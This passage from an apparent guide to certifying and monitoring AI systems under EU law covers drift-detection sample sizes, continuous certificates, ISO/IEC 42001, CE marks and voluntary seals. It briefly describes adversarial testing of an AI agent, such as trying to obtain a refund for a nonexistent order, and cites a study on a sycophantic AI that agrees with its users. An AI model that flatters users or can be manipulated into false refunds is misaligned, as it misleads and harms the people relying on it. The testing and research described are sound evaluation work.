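n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) / 0.03]² ≈ 383

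The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent chance. The vendor raises the alarm at 27 errors in 383 cases. It should expect about 19 if nothing has changed and about 31 if accuracy has fallen to 92 per cent.

If the vendor gets 100 outcomes a month, this takes nearly four months. Smaller declines take far longer:

| Accuracy falls from 95% to | Cases needed | Time at 100 a month |
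|---|---|---|
| 90% | 150 | 1.5 months |
| 92% | 383 | Nearly 4 months |
| 94% | About 3,120 | More than 2.5 years |

A program that handles 10,000 applications a month would make about 1,150 extra errors before the vendor had checked its 383 cases, and the vendor would still have a one in five chance of missing the problem. If only a fifth of the cases concern older applicants, noticing the same fall in accuracy for that group alone would take 19 months. The vendor can shorten this by checking more cases from older applicants, as long as it corrects for this when calculating overall accuracy.

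Monitoring catches sudden failures well but often misses gradual ones, unless the provider pays for many more correct answers to check the system's outputs against. A provider that promises to "continuously monitor accuracy" should state how many of these answers it gets each month and the smallest decline it could detect with them.

### From alarm to action

The provider should decide in advance what each alarm leads to and who may switch the system off, because a team under pressure will find reasons to wait. For the ranking program, the plan could look like this:

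| Signal | What to do at once | If a closer look confirms the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of applicants has shifted | Look for technical faults, and get correct answers for more cases from the new group | Restrict the program to the kinds of applicants it was tested on |
| 27 or more errors in 383 cases | Check a fresh sample and warn employers | Have recruiters read every application until a corrected version passes its tests |
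| One group's impact ratio falls below the limit | Stop automatic shortlisting for the jobs concerned | Find the cause, and review earlier rejections |
| Evidence that the program broke discrimination law | Stop the program, secure the logs and inform the authorities if the law requires it | Correct the fault and consider a new assessment |

ETSI gives an invented example in which a program forecasts an online retailer's sales. The stability index stays above its limit for three days and reaches 0.27. The program's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and its provider has eight days to retrain it. The example leaves out whether the retailer should keep ordering goods based on the forecasts in the meantime. For a program that decides who gets a job interview, the plan has to include a rule on whether to keep using its decisions during that time. Retraining also changes the system,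 so the provider has to check whether its change plan covers the retraining.

### What EU law requires after release

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing performance data for as long as a system is in use and using them to check whether it still complies. The effort must be proportionate to the risk. The data may come from deployers, who must also monitor the system and pass on relevant information. Article 72 doesn't specify how many cases to check or how quickly a provider must notice a decline in performance.

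The provider needs a monitoring plan as part of the technical documentation. The Commission was supposed to issue a uniform template, but in its Digital Omnibus proposal it asked lawmakers to drop the template and give providers more freedom. Providers should therefore check the amended Article 72(3) before writing a plan.

The starting date also needs checking. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of digital laws, lists the monitoring and incident-reporting duties as applying to AI in products such as lifts since 2 August 2026. That would be odd, because manufacturers would have to monitor compliance with requirements that do not bind them for another two years. A manufacturer should get legal advice before relying on either date.

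Under Annex VII, a notified body also carries out periodic surveillance audits, though the Act sets no interval for them. The provider must give the auditors access to the places where it designs, develops and tests the system. Because post-market monitoring is part of the quality management system, the auditors can check whether the provider collects the data it promised and acts on its own alerts. Most hiring software goes through internal control instead, which involves no follow-up audits by an outside body.

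Jacobs and colleagues, the experts from Germany's accreditation body, give the most careful argument for such audits. A system that keeps learning may get worse after the inspection, and an opaque one may behave in ways the inspector could not predict. They call examining the product alone "inconclusive" in these cases, because much depends on how the organisation handles changing behaviour and unforeseen events. The assessor therefore has to examine the organisation too, and surveillance of both has to continue while the system is in use.

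Accreditors supervise the companies that sell these audits, so their staff are not neutral. Their argument still holds, and it applies to more than learning and opaque systems. The sepsis program's alerts doubled without the program learning anything. However, an audit of the organisation can only partly replace missing evidence about the product. TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the breast implant maker PIP eight times without testing an implant. Surveillance of an AI system should include a fresh sample of cases that the auditor chooses, which Annex VII allows but does not require.

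*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that both of the Act's own procedures assume an assessment at a single point in time. It calls for research into monitoring whose results feed into periodic reassessments, so that systems that keep changing don't need full recertification every time they change. It also proposes requiring assessors to prove that they know the statistics of drift, a requirement that seems overdue if they are to judge monitoring plans.

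### Certificates that stay live

Continuous certification goes further by tying the certificate to a stream of data from the running system. In the notice *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*, Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute that helped write the ETSI specification, describes the specification as the first to allow automatic, continuous tracking of regulatory requirements for AI systems.

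Under the specification, the provider first collects the legal and technical requirements and translates them into metrics, each with a threshold and a measuring schedule. Stakeholders review this translation. Software then takes the measurements, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's status. A new cycle starts on a schedule, whenever the provider installs a new model, or after an event such as strong drift.

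The provider can use the results for a self-assessment or give an outside body access to them. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", in which the certifier's computers read the data and may renew or revoke the certificate automatically. The provider is liable for the integrity of the data, and the certifier for applying the rules correctly.

Automatic revocation is a bad idea at ordinary error rates. Suppose the certifier's software tests the ranking program on 383 new cases every month, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, and revokes the certificate after a failed test. A program that stays at exactly 95 per cent accuracy then has a 46 per cent chance of losing its certificate within a year. Cutting the monthly risk to about 0.4 per cent lowers the yearly risk to 5 per cent, but each test then needs about 720 cases to have the same chance of detecting a fall in accuracy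 to 92 per cent.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable models, has a better rule. When something important changes, the certificate gets a warning or a lower rating until someone has reviewed it. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on which changes are important enough to trigger this.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, adds that each piece of evidence should have a period of validity, and that someone should review it when that period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. Continuous assurance therefore does not require repeating every test all the time. Independent testers also challenge the monitoring itself at planned intervals. A certifier could do this by slipping 100 applications with known answers into the ranking program's normal workload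 and checking whether the monitoring reports the right number of errors.

### What a computer can check

Software can compare measurements with a standard only if it can read the standard. The standards body DKE wants to turn sentences such as "If the temperature is above 50°C" into structured data. For the ranking program, an entry might contain the metric "impact ratio", the limit 0.8 and the interval "monthly". If a committee later raised the limit, every vendor's software could pick up the new value and repeat the comparison. In its slides, DKE promises companies savings of 48 to 64 per cent on the work of applying standards, but that figure is for standards in general, not AI testing.

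In *Vorstellung der Ad-Hoc-Gruppe KI-Prüfung*, a presentation of the German working group on AI testing, Heß (2024) sensibly notes that software can test properties of the model or the system, such as its accuracy, but not how the organisation works, what processes it follows or how it obtained its data.

EN 18286 consists almost entirely of requirements that software cannot test, so even with a machine-readable version, software would have very little to check. Committees first have to agree on limits worth encoding, which is harder than settling the file format.

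Precise measurements can also mislead. In ETSI's other invented example, an assistant for customer-service staff passes because software found personal data in 0.3 per cent of its outputs and log entries, below the limit of 0.5 per cent. ETSI sets the limit above zero partly because the scanner raises false alarms. But if most of the hits are real, the assistant leaks personal data up to 3,000 times per million entries and is still rated "conformant". Somebody has to read a sample of the hits to find out how many are real, and a sample of the entries that were not flagged to check for personal data the scanner missed.

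### Who gets to see the data

ETSI gives each group a different view:

| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| Provider | Everything |
| Certifier or other assessment body | How requirements map to tests, test protocols, results and audit logs |
| Authority | Conformity status, deviations in risk and the link to legal requirements |
| Operator of the system | Dashboards and alerts |
| People affected | Public summaries on fairness, transparency and safety |

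A certifier that only receives results has to trust the provider's calculations. If the provider's software leaves out difficult cases, the certificate will remain valid even though it is based on bad data. The certifier should therefore be able to draw raw cases at random and recalculate the figures. Rejected applicants get the least information, although they have the strongest interest in knowing whether the program still works.

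DKE's workshop also presented a way to test a model without the vendor handing it to the tester. A neutral computing provider brings together the vendor's model, the tester's cases and the requirements, runs the test and releases the result. The vendor keeps its trade secrets, and the test cases don't leak into the next round of training. But employers hold some of the most important data, including whom they hired and how those people performed, and the vendor needs contracts that oblige employers to share it.

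ETSI also lets a provider's software query the status of a component from another company, such as a language model. This would help the vendor of the ranking program a great deal if the supplier ran such an assessment and gave customers access to it.

### Has anyone tried it?

There is little evidence from practice. *AuditMAI* (2024), a plan for a continuous auditing infrastructure, found that clear standards, requirements and tools were missing. ETSI has since provided a method, but its only examples are invented companies. DKE's slides describe a plan.

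Continuous auditing is more developed for cloud services than for AI, at least in research. *EMERALD* (2025), a paper on continuous certification of cloud services, reports that an EU project called MEDINA created a common framework for continuous audits. The project did not find a way to collect evidence uniformly across all layers of a service. Cloud services are also easier to audit than AI applications. A computer can look up whether a database is encrypted, but it has no clear answer to look up when the question is whether an applicant deserved a higher rank.

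The most concrete German experience comes from BITMARCK, an IT company that serves more than 80 per cent of Germany's statutory health insurers. Fink and colleagues describe how the company introduced their method, starting with a single team at the beginning of a project. The teams write down their decisions on risks such as discrimination at each stage of development, and a project may move to the next stage only once it meets a checklist. One data scientist found the first round an enormous amount of work and the second easier. Fink and colleagues warn that teams that fill in the records just before a deadline may use them only to justify what they have already done.

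This is useful preparation for an audit, but it is not continuous certification, and the paper does not propose a live certificate. It recommends tests for drift but does not report whether BITMARCK detected any, how long detection took or whether an auditor accepted the records. Its conclusion that the method has already proved effective is based on the impressions of people who use it, and one of its authors works for BITMARCK.

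A certifier and a willing vendor could try a modest version without waiting for machine-readable standards. The vendor would send its error counts every month, the certifier would recheck 50 randomly chosen cases and occasionally plant some of its own, and a person would decide whether to suspend the certificate. After a year, they could publish the number of alarms, the number of false alarms and the number of problems the planted cases exposed.

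## Reading certificates and test marks

An employer wants to buy a program that ranks job applicants, and the vendor sends a PDF with a seal and the words "certified AI". The employer can find out what the seal is worth by asking these questions in order:

1. What did the assessor examine? It may have been the program, the vendor's organisation or just one component.
2. Which version was it, and for what use? If the certificate names version 3 and the vendor now sells version 5, the vendor should explain who decided that the certificate still applies.
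3. Which requirements did it have to meet, and can the employer read them?
4. Who did the assessment, and is that body accredited for this kind of work?
5. What evidence did the assessor use? Running the program on fresh applications reveals more than reading the vendor's test report.
6. How long is the certificate valid, and what would end it early?
7. What did the assessor leave out?

If the first answer shows that the assessor examined only the vendor's organisation, the other answers won't show how the program treats older applicants. The employer should ask for test results instead.

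The answers belong in the assessment report, since a seal has no room for them. AIUC, a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, describes such a report for high-risk uses in finance in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board. The report's conclusion should identify the system and its permitted uses, the evidence, the limitations, the remaining risks, the person responsible and the changes that require a new assessment. A vendor can answer most of the questions by forwarding a report like this.

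### Six schemes compared

The entries on ISO/IEC 42001 in the table below come from *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) by UL Solutions, a large testing company. Other certifiers' terms may differ. The entries on the German "tested AI application" come from TÜV Saar's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), a public list of requirements.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The information here comes from *What is AIUC-1?* by Sigman (2026), who works for one of the standard's auditors, and from *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, a more critical review by Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive.

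| Scheme | Object and version | Requirements | Assessor and evidence | Validity | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation's AI management system; no product version | The standard's rules for managing AI | A certifier such as UL Solutions, from policies, risk assessments and development records | Usually three years, with yearly surveillance | Individual products and their output |
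| CE mark on a high-risk system | The system named in the declaration of conformity | The AI Act and any other EU law that requires the mark | The provider, sometimes with a notified body, from technical documentation and tests | No fixed end under self-assessment; at most four or five years for a notified body's certificate | Uses outside the intended purpose |
| TÜV SÜD's low-risk mark | One application, such as the control of a sliding door | A test programme for that application | TÜV SÜD, from its test programme | No period announced | Depends on the test programme |
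| TÜV Saar's "tested AI application" | One application and the processes around it | Seven areas, from legality to data protection | TÜV Saar, mostly from documents and processes | No period in the public requirements | A minimum level of performance |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | One product | Ethical criteria chosen for that product | Experts authorised by IEEE, from evidence for each criterion | No period on the programme's page | Criteria outside the product's ethics profile |
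| AIUC-1 | An AI agent that the vendor selects | More than 50 controls in six areas | AIUC tests the agent, and an auditor reviews the other evidence | A year between audits, with new tests every three months | Agents, tools and data outside the chosen scope |

The same questions work for a MISSION KI report, but the answer to the fourth may be "the provider's own staff".

### What ISO/IEC 42001 demands

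ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage the AI it develops or uses. The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system covers. Its leadership then adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. Staff assess the risks and, in a separate step, how the AI could affect individuals and society. They choose and carry out measures against the risks, audit themselves regularly and correct what isn't working.

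An annex lists 38 possible measures, such as recording where data come from, keeping logs and dividing responsibilities with suppliers. An organisation can leave some out, but it has to justify this in a document called the statement of applicability. A buyer should ask for that document, and also for the exact scope of the certificate, because a large company may have certified only one department and the ranking program may come from another.

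The standard covers testing, which makes its certificates easy to misread. One of its measures is for the organisation to define how it tests its AI systems and which criteria it uses. Suppose the vendor's rules require a fairness test before every release. The auditor picks three releases and finds a signed test report for each, so the vendor has followed its rules. The standard does not require the test results to reach a particular value, and the auditor does not have to repeat the tests.

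UL Solutions states that its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover any product, output or application, and does not guarantee safety or legality. Vendors may not suggest in their advertising that UL Solutions has endorsed their AI. A product page that calls a ranking program "certified by UL" because the vendor holds this certificate would therefore break UL Solutions' terms.

The terms also allow the certifier to carry out unannounced inspections. The vendor must report any change that could affect conformity before making it, including a new model, new training data or a change to an important supplier. If the vendor doesn't, the certificate becomes invalid. A buyer can't tell from the PDF whether the vendor has reported everything, so it is worth asking the certifier whether the certificate is still valid.

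ISO/IEC 42001 also gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Commission judged it unsuitable and cited EN 18286 instead. An organisation can meet ISO/IEC 42001 with objectives it has largely set itself, but the Act requires each high-risk system to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will probably find the AI Act easier to comply with, because it already has many of the necessary procedures and records. A buyer therefore has good reason to prefer that company over a similar one without the certificate, but not to skip questions about the product.

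### What the CE mark means on an AI system

The provider affixes the CE mark on its own responsibility; no authority awards it. For a program that ranks job applicants, no outsider needs to have examined it first.

If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the CE mark under Article 48 of the AI Act. For software, the mark can be digital, such as in the program's interface. If a face recognition system has a CE mark without a number, the buyer should ask why the provider did not need a notified body.

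The mark may also have nothing to do with AI. A camera with built-in face recognition can carry it today under the rules on electrical safety or radio equipment, even though the AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply yet. The buyer should therefore ask for the EU declaration of conformity, which names the product, the laws it complies with, any standards the provider used and any notified body.

TÜV SÜD also sells a voluntary certificate for the AI Act. It confirms that a product meets "some or all" of the Act's general technical requirements, so a buyer has to ask which ones. The certificate doesn't replace the declaration of conformity or entitle the provider to use the CE mark.

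The company also says in its announcement that a notified body must assess AI in higher risk classes. That is wrong for most of the areas listed in the Act, including employment and education, as Jacobs and colleagues make clear. A buyer who believed it would assume that an outsider had checked every high-risk system with a CE mark.

### Why a certified product can still lead to liability

The CE mark does not protect a maker from product liability, because liability depends on whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

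The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A product that meets every requirement behind its CE mark can therefore still be defective.

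Suppose a program that looks for melanomas in photographs has a CE mark and a certificate from a notified body. It works well on the test photographs, but none of them shows a melanoma under a fingernail, and the program misses almost all melanomas there. The instructions don't mention this weakness. A patient whose cancer the program misses can argue that doctors were entitled to expect either a correct result or a warning.

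The maker could cite its certificate as evidence that it had tested the program properly, but the certificate does not settle the case. The directive excuses a maker if a legal requirement caused the defect, but no law required this maker to leave fingernails out of the test. It also normally excuses a maker for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, but doctors have long known about melanomas under nails.

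If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes that the product was defective. Compliance is therefore worth the effort for the maker, even though it gives no immunity. IEEE lists "reduce liability and risk" among the benefits of its certification, which is fair if it means that better testing prevents harm and leaves useful records.

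The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. A job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects will usually have to rely on discrimination law instead. The employer can't defend unjustified discrimination by pointing to a certificate.

The employer can't expect much from the certifier either. UL Solutions limits its liability to the fees its customer has paid, and the employer is not its customer. Any promise that matters to the employer, such as a minimum accuracy or a right to test the program, should be in the contract with the vendor.

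### Voluntary marks for applications

TÜV Saar first checks that the application is an AI system and that the law does not prohibit it. The other requirements concern transparency, management, documentation and monitoring, development and testing, data, and data protection. The company has to define how it evaluates the quality and safety of its system, but the public list sets no minimum result. The company also has to document that its data are suitable and free of bias, but the list specifies no way to measure bias.

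This mark is more informative than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate because it concerns a particular application, but it is still mainly evidence that the company has suitable procedures. The assessors may use more detailed criteria than the public ones, so a buyer should ask for the report.

TÜV SÜD's mark for low-risk AI is closer to an ordinary product test. Its first uses are for algorithms that help automatic sliding doors save energy and for autonomous transport vehicles in warehouses and factories. The test programmes cover energy efficiency, robustness, data processing and functional safety. Writing a programme for each application makes sense because a door and a vehicle can fail in very different ways. But it means two products with the same mark may have passed different tests, and TÜV SÜD's announcement doesn't give the thresholds for passing.

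IEEE CertifAIEd deals with ethics. The company and the experts agree on what to examine, then draw up an ethics profile, which determines the criteria the experts use to assess the product. IEEE lists the subjects as transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, and says the City of Vienna holds the mark. It has published the accountability criteria in its *Ontological Specification for Ethical Accountability* (2022), and a register lists certified products. The mark looks the same whether the profile has few criteria or many, so buyers need to see the profile too.

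Germany's TÜV organisations plan to offer a joint AI certification programme from 2027, according to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* (26 November 2026). A software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a provider of care advice took part in the pilot. Companies can choose individually from three modules, AI Core Check, AI Risk Coverage and AI Assurance, according to an article of the same title in *manage it*, so "TÜV-certified AI" will mean little unless the vendor names the module.

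### A certificate for AI agents

An agent that can issue refunds or change customer records needs different tests from a program that only answers questions. AIUC-1, launched in 2025, is the closest thing to an established certificate for such agents. Since July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has let certified companies show the AIUC-1 mark in its public register (Lagonsin, 2026, *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*). In October AIUC also announced a joint certification with the US accountants' association AICPA (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

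AIUC-1's main strength is that testers attack the agent. According to the auditing firm Schellman, certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. For the mail-order shop's service assistant, a tester could try to get a refund for an order that never existed. The shop would learn much more from that than from a certificate for the software company's management system.

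The scheme's weakness is its lack of independence. As Zeltser points out, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor. According to Sigman's description of the process, AIUC also helps the vendor fix any gaps before testing the agent. This is another problem, and the accreditation standard for product certifiers rightly keeps advice and certification separate.

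AIUC's founders reply that they have an incentive to be strict because they would have to pay if certified agents caused losses. This argument is reasonable for losses the insurance covers, but weaker for harm that never leads to a claim, such as an unnoticed leak of customers' addresses.

Zeltser recommends treating the report as useful evidence and asking which tools, model versions and data flows it covers. Buyers should also request the results of the latest quarterly test, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Documents alone can be enough to meet some of the safety and society requirements, so buyers should check what the assessors tested for those.

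### Do labels change what people do?

In a survey for the TÜV organisations, 73 per cent of respondents considered voluntary AI certificates and seals from independent bodies important. Fifty-five per cent trusted independent testing organisations to check AI reliably, compared with 6 per cent for manufacturers. The TÜV organisations sell such certificates, and people who call a seal important may still ignore it when deciding.

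*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 520 online participants, who imagined investing part of an inheritance. One group had an automated adviser and received no further information about it. Another learned that a reliable agency had certified the adviser's processes as unbiased. For a third group, a mathematical proof showed that the adviser took their investment preferences into account. A fourth had a certified human adviser.

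These differences had almost no effect on trust or on how much people invested, though they affected how well people felt they understood the adviser. The median investment was higher with the mathematically verified adviser (€65,000 compared with €50,000), but this is weak evidence for an effect. The abstract also gives the total available as €10,000, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

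Ignoring the certificate may have been sensible, since unbiased processes don't make an investment profitable. Participants reacted much more strongly to learning whether an investment had succeeded or failed, which is less sensible because one result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality.

Earlier studies had conflicting results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes researchers who first found that seals did not increase trust in online shops but years later found that they worked well. This may be because a label helps most when people are unsure about a system and adds little when they already trust it.

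People may value a label more if it removes a risk completely. In the experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label guaranteeing that a personalised AI system would not leak their data. Users of the system were willing to pay more than the label's economic value to them. The paper cautions that many real labels could not send such a strong signal. None of the certificates in the table guarantees that nothing will go wrong.

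Warnings have a limited effect too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on an AI system that tends to agree with its users. Participants saw no label, a notice that they were dealing with AI, a warning about this tendency, or a warning that also described its impact. The notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered trust in the system's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, where the smallest effect of interest had been set in advance at 0.15. The warnings had little effect on whether people followed the system's advice.

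Some evidence suggests that people read more into a label than it contains. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars and then judge three scenarios. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change these judgements, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, neither of which a test mark normally establishes.

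That experiment used a text about AI, not a real certificate, and the participants were not professional buyers. For procurement, a more useful experiment would be to show buyers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and ask them whether anyone had tested the vendor's product. If many said yes, certifiers would have a good reason to print "no product tested" next to the seal.
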